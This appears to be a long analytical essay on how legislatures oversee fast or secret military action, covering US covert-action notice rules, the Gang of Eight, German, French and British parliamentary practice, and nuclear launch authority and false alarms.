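The two sides settled in 1989, when President George H.W. Bush assured the committees in a White House letter that he expected to give prior notice in almost every case, and otherwise to give notice "within a few days". He added that he would base any longer delay on his constitutional powers. The Senate intelligence committee then dropped the 48-hour rule from a pending bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*.

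Bush nevertheless refused to sign the next year's intelligence bill. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi link the veto to the 48-hour limit, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) gives a different main reason. The bill would have treated any request that a foreign government or private citizen carry out a covert action as a covert action itself, and Bush feared this would inhibit diplomats. The committee's account is more convincing because the committee had already given up the 48-hour rule.

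Bush's secondary objection was to the report accompanying the bill, which defined "timely fashion" as "within a few days", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. He had used the same words in his letter, but the letter left him free to make exceptions, whereas an official explanation of the statute could have been held against him or a later president. The two sides revised the report, and the law still does not define "timely fashion".

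### What the 1991 law requires

Bush signed the revised bill on 14 August 1991, as Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, records. With later amendments, its main rules are now in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of title 50:

- The president must put a finding in writing before the action. If there is no time, someone must record the decision when the president makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours.
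- A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, apart from this emergency exception, and it cannot authorise a violation of the Constitution or a statute.
- The president must report the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances the report may go to the Gang of Eight instead.
- A president who gives no prior notice must fully inform both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.
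- The same notice rules apply to any significant change in an approved action, or a significant new undertaking under an existing finding. The president must consider, among other things, whether it risks lives or a serious diplomatic dispute.

The ban on retroactive findings addresses what Reagan did in December 1985, but the law does much less about his failure to tell Congress in 1986. Its 48-hour limit is for putting an emergency decision in writing, not for telling Congress about it. A president could decide on Monday, sign the finding on Wednesday and still argue that "timely" notice could wait for months.

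The procedure does not have to slow an urgent operation, because the president can decide orally and tell Congress afterwards. The committees also cannot refuse permission, which Senator Howard Baker insisted on making explicit in 1980.

### The programme disclosed in 2009

In June 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told the intelligence committees about a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from them since 2001. It involved plans to send small teams to capture or kill al-Qaeda leaders. Panetta had learned of it only the day before and had cancelled it. Officials said that it had never become fully operational, so it could be argued that the CIA had not yet owed Congress notice. The law requires notice before a covert action starts but does not specify when planning and training become part of one.

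The table compares this delay with earlier ones.

| Operation | Start or approval | When members of Congress learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape of six Americans from Iran | After 4 November 1979 | After 28 January 1980 | Up to 12 weeks |
| Attempt to rescue the other hostages | CIA operatives entered Iran several months before the raid | After 24 April 1980 | Several months |
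| Arms sales to Iran | Finding of 17 January 1986 | 12 November 1986 | 10 months |
| Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for Afghan rebels | March 1986 | Two days later, committee leaders only | 2 days |
| Counterterrorism programme | 2001 | June 2009 | 8 years |

The committees had already given their views only on the Stinger decision, which they had discussed with the administration for a year. In the other four cases, officials had at least weeks to speak to eight people, so faster communications would have made no difference.

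### The Gang of Eight in practice

Congress expected presidents to use the Gang of Eight rarely. In 1991 the negotiators of the final bill wrote that it was for actions so sensitive or dangerous that as few people as possible should know. President Reagan's earlier notifications did not always fit that standard. In November 1985 his administration told only the eight leaders about non-lethal aid to UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. Four months later it briefed the full committees on weapons for UNITA, surely the more dangerous step. By then UNITA's leader had visited Washington to win support in Congress, so the wider briefing may have had more to do with politics than with secrecy.

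After the Cold War, covert action increasingly targeted terrorists and drug traffickers. The CIA's history describes greater use of limited notice in this period, because the operations often exposed sensitive sources and put lives at risk. A congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested that most notices about operations against Osama bin Laden had gone only to the Gang of Eight.

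Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* complain that the eight members of Congress who are notified cannot take notes, consult their own lawyers or discuss what they have heard with committee colleagues. Supporters reply that these members are powerful enough to take their concerns directly to the president and work to cut off funding. But a leader who is not allowed to explain why will find it hard to persuade colleagues to cut funding. The sponsors of the 1980 act intended the eight to decide when to tell the full committees, yet the committees' published rules do not appear to contain a procedure for doing so.

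In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to shift control over limited briefings from the president to the intelligence committees. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes in 2010. The president must now give the reasons for a limited briefing in writing, and all committee members receive a general description of the matter. Within 180 days the president must either show the finding to every member or restate in writing why access must stay limited. This review can help with a programme that lasts years, but a week-long operation will be long over by the deadline.

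### When notice changed a plan

In July 1975 President Ford signed a finding to support two groups in Angola's civil war, and the CIA briefed the committees. Senator Dick Clark attended a briefing, then travelled to Africa and learned that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of the same groups. He proposed a ban on the funding. Press reports helped it pass, and Ford signed it into law on 9 February 1976, about seven months after the finding. Congress had never before stopped a covert action by refusing to fund it.

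The Senate intelligence committee also forced a change in the covert operation in Nicaragua. In 1983 it refused to approve more money for the contras until Reagan clarified his aims. In September he issued a new finding, under which CIA personnel would support the contras without taking part in paramilitary operations. Within months CIA officers were leading attacks on Nicaraguan harbours, according to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, and the agency was responsible for mining some of them. The CIA's director, William Casey, had mentioned the mining twice in committee hearings, but the committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, was taken aback to read about the agency's role in the Wall Street Journal. Most members thought the mining was close to an act of war and that Casey should have given it much more than a passing reference. Casey apologised, and Congress cut off the contras' funding later that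 year.

Panama is the clearest case of a committee objecting before an operation went ahead. In 1988 Reagan signed a finding that authorised the CIA to work with Panamanian officers to remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate committee voted 13 to 1 to ask Reagan to withdraw the finding. The administration thought the committee was overreacting, but it promised to warn Noriega if it learned that the officers planned to assassinate him.

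President George H.W. Bush cancelled that promise in 1989, and the committee did not insist on it. When a group of officers failed to overthrow Noriega that October, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, partly blamed the committee for the lack of American support. The committee's chairman, David Boren, replied that the committee had approved all the money and authority the administration requested. Scowcroft may have exaggerated, since the officers had refused the CIA's help. Even so, one committee's objection had changed the terms of a secret operation without a vote in either chamber.

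The CIA's history concludes that most administrations back down if a committee still objects after a full discussion, although this has not happened often. A president will want Congress's support if the operation becomes public or fails, and will need its money if the operation lasts into another budget year. The committees have less leverage over a short operation, because the president can start it with money from a reserve fund that Congress fills in advance, and it may be over before the next budget.

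The notice rules for covert action have worked somewhat better than the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour report, because notice usually came early enough for someone to object. Presidents also had less reason to resist the rules, since a briefing gives Congress no veto and starts no 60-day clock. A president who complies gives up little except secrecy. But compliance with the covert-action rules is harder to check. Anyone can read the unclassified war powers reports, whereas the public usually learns of a missing covert-action notice only after a leak or an official admission. The Congressional Research Service could not establish whether presidents had consistently followed even the basic conditions for Gang of Eight briefings.

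### Secret military operations

The legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities, so the president does not have to sign a finding or tell the intelligence committees about them. The law professor Robert Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, describes two ways of reading this exception. Some lawyers ask whether an operation resembles what armed forces have done in the past. Others rely on a compromise between Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration. Under that compromise, the exception covers operations that military personnel both command and carry out, provided that fighting is under way or that the president or defence secretary has approved planning for it.

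After 2001, special forces increasingly worked far from recognised battlefields, and Congress required separate notices for these operations. Section 130f of title 10 of the US Code covers "sensitive military operations", mainly those to kill or capture people outside areas of active hostilities. Section 395, which Congress modelled on it in 2017, covers military cyber operations meant to have effects in foreign countries where American forces are not already fighting. Both sections require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees in writing within 48 hours.

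The timing of the notice can depend on who carries out the operation. If the CIA captures someone in secret, the president should normally tell members of Congress beforehand. If soldiers do it as a traditional military activity, the Pentagon can wait until the prisoner is in custody. For a raid that lasts one night, the timing determines whether anyone in Congress has a chance to object. Ravert (2026), in *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*, adds that dividing oversight between military and intelligence committees makes it harder for either to get a complete view.

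In 2018 Congress acted to speed up the approval of secret military cyber operations. Approvals had been delayed because government departments had argued for years over whether these operations needed a presidential finding. Congress complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the question. It specified that such operations count as traditional military activities, which need no finding, as long as the president or the defence secretary authorises them. Chesney points out that the White House has less reason to examine a plan the defence secretary can approve than one the president must sign. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the intelligence committees should still hear about a cyber operation that forms part of a covert action.

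Congress has added other safeguards. Since 2013 the Pentagon has had to brief the armed services committees every quarter on significant cyber operations. Under a 2019 law, the defence secretary must also tell the committees within 15 days if the president delegates cyber powers that would normally require top-level approval. A further notice must describe the operations the secretary approves under those powers, including their aims and the countries involved. These notices may be more useful for fast operations than the 48-hour rule, because they can reach Congress before the plans are used.

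There is little public evidence of how well the Pentagon has complied. Chesney wrote in 2020 that judging the system would require extensive interviews with the people who run it. The notices matter more because, under the executive branch's reading of "hostilities", a cyber operation alone would not require a report under the War Powers Resolution.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after a months-long military build-up in the Caribbean. President Trump announced the operation the same day and said the United States would "run the country" until a transition. Because the government openly acknowledged its role, the raid itself was not a covert action. The War Powers Resolution still required Trump to consult Congress first if possible.

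The administration did not notify Congress before the raid. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials called members of Congress immediately afterwards, and argued that prior notice was impractical because the raid depended on conditions that might be right on any of several nights. Trump said the reason was that Congress leaks.

Secrecy was a serious concern, because a warning could have let Maduro escape or prepare an ambush, but Congress had created the Gang of Eight partly to address such concerns. Rubio's argument about timing is weaker. While the forces waited night after night for the right conditions, the president could have described the plan to those eight members without naming the hour.

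On 8 January the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further military action in Venezuela without authorisation. Five Republicans voted in favour, but two of them, Todd Young and Josh Hawley, changed sides after the administration gave them assurances about its plans. On 14 January the Senate blocked the resolution 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders argued that the resolution no longer qualified for the Senate's fast procedure because American forces were not engaged in hostilities in Venezuela.

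## How do other democracies treat operations that end before parliament can vote?

American presidents have often finished a short operation before Congress could act. Other democracies have different rules. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, must normally consent before armed forces go into action abroad. The French government must inform parliament within three days and needs a vote only if the operation lasts longer than four months. British ministers can legally act without a vote, although since 2003 they have often asked the House of Commons first.

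### Germany: consent first, except in imminent danger

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (1994) held, in a case about NATO and United Nations missions, that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to armed deployments, generally in advance. The court inferred this rule from the constitution's articles on the armed forces, which in its view together create a "parliamentary army" that the executive does not control alone.

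The Bundestag set out a procedure for applying the ruling in the Parliamentary Participation Act, published in the official law gazette in March 2005 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2005). The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. For minor deployments, consent is automatic after seven days unless a parliamentary group or five per cent of members ask for a debate. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent.

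Section 5 of the Act lets the government act without prior consent in urgent cases, where the danger is imminent and the deployment cannot wait, or where a public debate would endanger people whom soldiers are trying to rescue. The government must still inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and request consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the operation has to end. The Act sets no limit in hours. Urgency depends on what would happen if the government waited, not on how short the operation is.

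The German government has broken the consent rule at least once. In spring 2003, German soldiers flew in NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a Bundestag vote. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2008 that the government should have obtained the Bundestag's approval (*Deployment of German soldiers in AWACS aircraft over Turkey required the approval*).

### The rescue from Libya

A rescue in Libya brought the exception for urgency before the court. An uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011, and employees of German companies were stranded at Nafurah, a desert camp 400 kilometres south of Benghazi. The German armed forces were still preparing a large evacuation, Operation Pegasus. *Zur Reichweite des wehrverfassungsrechtlichen Parlamentsvorbehalts für den Einsatz bewaffneter Streitkräfte in Eilfällen* (2015), the full German text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's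 ruling, records what happened almost hour by hour.

On 24 February the government's crisis team decided to fly the workers out the next morning without an armed escort. The military's operations command judged the threat more serious and insisted on armed guards and aircraft with missile protection. The government accepted a day's delay to get them. On the evening of 25 February the chancellor approved the mission, and the foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups and asked them to keep it secret. Two aircraft left Crete at 2.17 the next afternoon with 20 armed soldiers besides the crews. They spent about 45 minutes on the ground and were back by 7.29, without any fighting, with 132 people, 22 of them German.

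The government never asked the Bundestag for consent, even afterwards. It argued that a humanitarian evacuation in which it expected no fighting was not an armed deployment. In March the Bundestag rejected a motion demanding that the government request consent, and in August the Green parliamentary group sued. German law lets a minority parliamentary group defend the Bundestag's rights in court even when the majority does not want to. American judges have dismissed similar suits by legislators.

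The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) came four and a half years after the flight. The Greens lost, but the court also rejected the government's main argument. It held that:

- An evacuation requires consent if there is a concrete expectation that soldiers will become involved in fighting, however small or humanitarian the mission and however peacefully it ends.
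- When danger is imminent, the government's order is as valid as one the Bundestag has approved. If the Bundestag later refuses consent, the troops must come home, but the refusal does not make the start of the operation unlawful.
- The court can fully review whether the danger was imminent, using the facts the government had at the time. The government has discretion only over whether the operation makes political and military sense.
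- If the operation ends before the earliest possible vote, the government need not seek one. It must promptly inform the Bundestag of the reasons, the legal basis, the course of the operation and the result, normally in writing and to all members.

Most German legal scholars had thought the government should still bring a finished operation before the Bundestag, even if the vote changed nothing. The court replied that the consent rule gives members a share in a decision, and that once an operation is over there is nothing left to decide. This is logical, but it exempts the operations that finish fastest from a vote. Members can still ask questions, hold debates or, in an extreme case, replace the chancellor.

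Full review of urgency is a strong safeguard in principle, but this case did not test it because both sides agreed that the danger had been imminent. The court did not have to consider whether the Bundestag could have met during the day the military spent getting better aircraft. The answer may well have been no, since a public debate could have alerted armed groups near the camp.

The court also did not rule on whether the government had met its duty to inform parliament, because the Greens had not complained about this. Group and committee leaders heard about the rescue the same evening. But the first written account that the judgment records every member receiving was the government's answer to an opposition question, distributed on 4 April, 37 days after the flight.

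### France: three days, then four months

Until 2008 the French parliament's main formal power over the use of force was to authorise a declaration of war, and no government had asked it to do so under the 1958 constitution. *La déclaration de guerre et les interventions armées à l’étranger*, a briefing from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, explains how a reform that year expanded Article 35 of the constitution. The government must now inform parliament of a military intervention abroad and its aims within three days of the start. Parliament may debate the information but not vote on it. If the intervention lasts more than four months, the government needs parliament's authorisation to continue, but only once, however long the operation lasts. If parliament is not in session at the four-month point, it votes when the next session opens.

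Article 35 has no exception for urgency because the government never needs consent to begin an operation. The president and ministers decide when to act, and nobody has to establish whether they could have waited. Deputies who introduced a bill in the current Assemblée nationale criticised these rules as hardly binding.

By September 2023 parliament had voted seven times under the four-month rule and approved every extension. The Libya vote, on 12 July 2011, came 115 days after the air strikes began. By then, as in the American votes on Iran, a no vote would have meant abandoning a campaign already under way.

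One disputed case is Operation Barkhane, which replaced the French missions in Mali and Chad in August 2014. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the government had neither held a debate nor requested an extension. Parliament had approved both earlier missions, so Barkhane arguably just continued them. The briefing's list of votes includes none on Barkhane.

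The French government needs parliament's approval to continue a military operation beyond four months, so short strikes never reach a vote. In April 2018 France joined the United States and Britain in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites. Mélenchon, Autain and colleagues, in *Amendement n° CL1494*, objected that parliament had not authorised the strikes and proposed a new vote every four months. The amendment failed, but it would not have affected strikes that ended in one night.

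In September 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced on television that France would send soldiers, radars and defence systems to protect Yanbu, an energy site in Saudi Arabia. According to LCP's *Envoi de militaires français en Arabie Saoudite* (2026), he said this would not draw France into any conflict. The left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon cited Article 35 to demand a debate and then a vote, and asked what France would do if someone attacked the base. Article 35 requires no vote in the first four months, so no vote would be required before late January 2027. Long before then, an attack on the site could force France to decide whether to fight back.

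### The United Kingdom: a custom that ministers interpret

British ministers can send forces into action without a vote in Parliament, using powers they exercise for the Crown under the royal prerogative. Tony Blair nevertheless sought and won MPs' approval for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and later governments often followed that example. The Cabinet Manual of 2011, the government's guide to its own procedures, acknowledged a convention of giving the Commons a debate before committing troops. It made an exception for emergencies but did not define them.

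On 29 August 2013 the Commons rejected a government motion on military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron dropped the plan. According to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?*, no prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782. The convention seemed to many observers to have become binding. The defeat is good evidence that a prior vote can stop an operation, but it doesn't show that a government has to hold one, because Cameron chose to.

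Most British deployments since 2003 have had prior parliamentary approval, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, with important exceptions. In 2013, the government sent military assets to Mali without a vote. Ministers said they were answering an emergency request in support of a United Nations resolution, and that British forces had no combat role. In April 2018, Theresa May's government carried out strikes on Syria without a prior vote, giving a humanitarian justification. May made a statement to the Commons afterwards but did not hold a retrospective vote. The strikes came a week after the suspected gas attack that prompted them. Parliament was in recess, but the government could have recalled it, as David Cameron had over Syria in 2013.

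In January 2024 Britain attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. O'Grady reports in *Does the government need parliament's approval to take military action?* that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called a cabinet meeting and briefed the Labour leader, the shadow defence secretary and the Speaker of the Commons. Sunak described the strikes as limited and as self-defence. His briefings resembled notice to the Gang of Eight in Washington, but no statute required them.

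The Iran war raised the separate question of who may use British bases. On 20 February 2026, eight days before the war, an MP asked whether ministers would seek approval before letting foreign forces launch operations from them. On 1 March the prime minister announced that Britain had accepted an American request to use bases for "specific and limited defensive purposes", to stop Iran firing missiles across the region. The MP waited until 24 March for an answer, which was longer than most of the short operations in this history lasted. In that answer, *Military Operations*, the defence minister Carns (2026) said that the government considers such permissions case by case.

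Some UK MPs want to replace the convention with a law. Liberal Democrat Richard Foord's *Military Action Bill* (2025) would require approval for deployments. It includes exemptions for emergencies and treaty obligations, and a procedure for retrospective approval. Two bills introduced in March 2026, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* and the *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill*, would also cover foreign use of British bases. All three are private members' bills, which rarely become law without government support.

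### Exceptions for urgency as decisions get faster

The three systems differ most in who can contest a claim of urgency.

| | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule before an operation | Bundestag consents | No consent needed | Convention of a Commons vote |
| Meaning of urgency | Imminent danger, or a rescue that publicity would endanger | No definition needed | An undefined emergency |
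| Who decides | Government, then the Constitutional Court if someone sues | Government | Government |
| If the operation ends in a day | Prompt written account, no vote | Information within three days, no vote | Usually a statement, no required vote |
| Breaches or disputed cases | Turkey 2003 | Barkhane 2014 | Mali 2013, Syria 2018, Yemen 2024 |

Military speed can shorten the operation, the time available to decide on it, or both. At Nafurah both were short. The 2018 strikes on Syria were brief, but governments had days to consider them. Under the German test, the month of preparation before the 2026 Iran war would make it hard to claim there was no time for a vote, no matter how many targets the forces could hit on the first day. The 38 days of bombing would have ended well before Article 35 required a vote.

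AI could weaken the German rule in two ways. First, if more attacks leave only minutes to respond, the government will be able to use the exception more often without abusing it. The Federal Constitutional Court warned that too much executive discretion could turn an exceptional power into a regular one, but judges can only reject false claims of urgency, so they could not prevent frequent use when the urgency is real. Second, AI could help forces finish more operations before the Bundestag can meet. A government that exaggerated the urgency of a one-day operation would avoid both the vote before it and the later one. It might still lose in court, but the two German cases took about five years each.

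The reasoning of Germany's Bundesverfassungsgericht in the Libyan case also suggests when a parliament might vote on the use of weapons that react very quickly. The court observed that once the aircraft had entered Libyan airspace, an attack would have triggered an immediate armed response that the government could no longer influence. The important decision was therefore to send the soldiers with authority to shoot. By the same logic, a parliament could vote on deploying an autonomous weapon and on its permitted uses, but not on each time it fires. This works for a planned deployment, but not when the government must decide within hours whether to deploy.

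Cyber operations are even harder for parliaments to check because they may involve no visible movement of troops. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* argues that autonomous cyber tools could draw states into serious tension or armed conflict without advance notice, and that the British and French parliaments, like Congress, already struggle to oversee smaller operations. It also warns that these tools may shift influence within governments from foreign, intelligence and justice ministries to defence ministries. That would weaken another check, since a foreign minister or government lawyer may be able to object even when parliament has no time to vote, provided that someone asks them before the system acts.

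## What checks a decision that must be made in minutes?

Nuclear command is the oldest case of a military decision that must be made too quickly for any legislature to take part. Since the 1960s, American presidents have had to be ready to decide within minutes whether to respond to a reported missile attack, and Congress has no part in that decision. Nuclear states rely on other safeguards, most of them put in place long before a crisis.

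### From detection to launch

A missile fired from the other side of the world can reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast in about 15, according to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018). The table gives a rough timetable for the slower attack, combining Blair's launch times with the Cold War warning times in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newer radars may detect the missiles sooner.

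| Minutes after the enemy launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors |
| About 15 | Radars in the far north begin to track the missiles themselves |
| 15–25 | Officers assess the threat and brief the president, who chooses a response |
| 25–30 | The order goes out and American land-based missiles launch |
| 30 | The first enemy warheads land |

Analysts assess the warning before anyone calls the president. Under the main test described in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, a threat counts as credible only if two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, both detect it. Analysts also consider whether the international situation makes an attack plausible.

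If the threat still looks real, an emergency conference connects the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options. Blair reports that this briefing may last as little as 30 seconds.

The president then chooses, probably from a set of prepared options, and gives a code to prove his or her identity. Pentagon staff send the order straight to the launch crews, which takes a couple of minutes. As many as 400 land-based missiles could launch within five minutes of the president's decision, and submarines could fire in about 15 minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) points out that nobody can recall a missile after launch and that none carries a self-destruct mechanism. A later vote to stop, like those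 on Iran, would therefore not affect missiles already in flight.

In the timetable above, an order must come within ten minutes of radar confirmation to save the land-based missiles. Part of that time goes to assessing the threat, gathering the advisers and briefing the president. Blair estimates that this leaves the president six minutes or less. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, estimated three to seven minutes for the late Cold War.

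The limit depends on strategy as well as flight times, because it applies to a president who wants to launch the land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can take as long as he or she needs, and that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on a launch before impact. Blair thinks the practice is different, because presidents still face pressure to decide at once in nuclear exercises. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, recalled a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first warhead arrived. These accounts are compatible, because a president has the right to wait even though the checklists and the people on the call may encourage haste.

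### One person's authority

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The order does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Blair adds that the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order, and that key advisers have often failed to join the conference in time during exercises and real alerts. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes the retired general Michael Hayden as saying that the system was "not designed to debate the decision".

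Officers may refuse an illegal order, and two heads of Strategic Command have called this a safeguard. Blair considers it a weak one. The order reaches the firing crews at the same time as senior commanders, who would almost certainly be too late to stop it. Military lawyers have also approved the war plans in advance, so a crew would have little reason to think an order to carry one out was illegal.

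Congress has no set role in a decision made in minutes. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance", but a president with six minutes could fairly say that consultation was not possible. The report that the law requires within 48 hours would be due almost two days after the first warheads landed. An attack on the United States is also one of the three grounds the law recognizes for a president to use force, so Congress would have little legal basis for objecting to retaliation.

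The president can use the same procedure to launch nuclear weapons first as to respond to incoming missiles, even though a first strike may have no outside deadline. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have banned first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised it. Blair worries that this could prevent a president from stopping an imminent North Korean strike, and that an authorisation given early in a crisis would still leave the president free to make a terrible decision later. Both objections are reasonable, but the bill does separate the decision to respond to an attack, which may have to be made in six minutes, from the decision to strike first, which could be considered for weeks.

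### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

American duty officers dealt with doubtful signals every day. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, they held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a conference at the next level, which brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. No conference had ever been held at the highest level, which includes the president.

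| Date | What failed | Duration | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live American system | 8 minutes until the all-clear | Radars saw nothing, and tensions were low |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into warning messages | 33 minutes | Sensors saw nothing, the numbers made no sense, and the command posts received different ones |
| 6 June 1980 | The same chip failed during a test | 17 minutes | Sensors again saw nothing, and the fault was already under investigation |
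| 26 September 1983 | Soviet software misread satellite data | At least a few minutes | There were few missiles, no visual confirmation and a new, unreliable system |

The 1979 alarm was the most realistic. Screens at four command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack, which a later National Security Archive posting put at 1,400 missiles. Bomber crews went to their aircraft, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, credits the calm state of US–Soviet relations and the radar crews, who reported no missiles, with keeping the alarm from escalating.

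The test data ran for three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that after eight minutes NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, was confident that there was no attack. The headline of the Archive's later posting says NORAD concluded the opposite at that point, but the Foundation's account fits better with what the radar crews reported.

Wright blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and that it could have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system (GAO, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

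The June 1980 false alarms came from test messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and a faulty chip changed some zeros to twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June almost minute by minute. At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By 2.27 bomber crews had orders to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but more false numbers appeared. The duty officer at the Pentagon called one conference and then a higher-level one, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2.58, by which time a real missile from the Soviet Union would already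 have landed.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people had recognised the error within minutes and prevented any irrevocable step. The 2023 reconstruction is less reassuring because it shows that officers kept following checklists that assumed an attack could come at any moment, even though they could see from their own sensor data that nothing was coming. On 6 June, three days after the first false alarm, the bomber crews started their engines again. The people in the process helped, but they were slow to act on what they already believed.

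In Gates's account, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The missile counts don't establish which date is right, because a chip that turned zeros into twos could have produced 2,200 but not 250.

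In 1983 Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported one American launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment, but they could not see any launch in the satellite pictures, and he reported that the alarm was false. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Petrov thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve many more missiles, and that the system was too new to trust. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

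Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Soviet leaders planned to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before launching. On a warning alone, the most they would probably have done was issue a "preliminary command", which switched on the channels for a launch order. Podvig's account of the procedure is convincing, although the evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews, and nobody can know how leaders would have used the procedure when frightened.

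Chambers and colleagues point out that every past false warning was cleared up before a president had to decide. Blair replies that this is less comforting now, because there are more missile launches to track and presidents have several times been notified of an ambiguous threat while it was still in progress. Some of the officers' doubts about the warnings also depended on politics. In 1979 and 1983 they could tell themselves that nobody starts a nuclear war out of nowhere, which would have been much harder to believe in October 1962.

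### Making time in the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Analysts thought the missiles were not yet ready to fire. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while a small group of advisers argued about how to respond. Many at first favoured air strikes, which would probably have killed Soviet soldiers and put pressure on Moscow to retaliate. By the time Kennedy revealed the missiles on television on 22 October, he had chosen a naval blockade. It took effect two days later, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

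Secrecy delayed both the public pressure to act and any Soviet reaction. The blockade then gave Khrushchev time to decide, since his ships could stop or turn back without anyone firing. It also let Kennedy order air strikes later. Neither secrecy nor the blockade gave Congress much influence. Kennedy had already decided when he briefed its leaders, about two hours before his broadcast. Some senators urged him to invade, so earlier consultation might have made him less cautious.

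Kennedy could make time to deliberate because the Soviets were still setting up their missiles in Cuba. A president who has just heard that missiles are in the air cannot do this. Governments that discover a threat days ahead usually still have room to deliberate, although commercial satellites would now make it harder to keep the discovery secret for a week.

### Substitutes for deliberation, and where else they would work

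**Plans approved in advance** let people debate a decision while they still have time. Nuclear planners prepare options for different circumstances, and lawyers review them. But a plan may not suit the crisis, and Blair doubts that the legal review was rigorous. Conventional forces also prepare targets in advance, as the Americans did for the first day of the Iran war. Advance planning works best for targets that change slowly, such as missile silos. Out-of-date information contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. Cyber plans can go out of date in a day if a network's owner fixes the flaw the attackers meant to use.

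**Technical locks** prevent people from using a weapon without authority. American nuclear crews need an unlock code, which arrives with the launch order. Locks don't restrain a president, who is the source of that authority. They are practical for nuclear weapons because forces rarely expect to fire them. An army that fires thousands of shells and missiles a week could not wait for a code from the capital each time, although it could lock a few especially dangerous weapons. Cyber tools are harder to lock because people can copy them and remove the lock.

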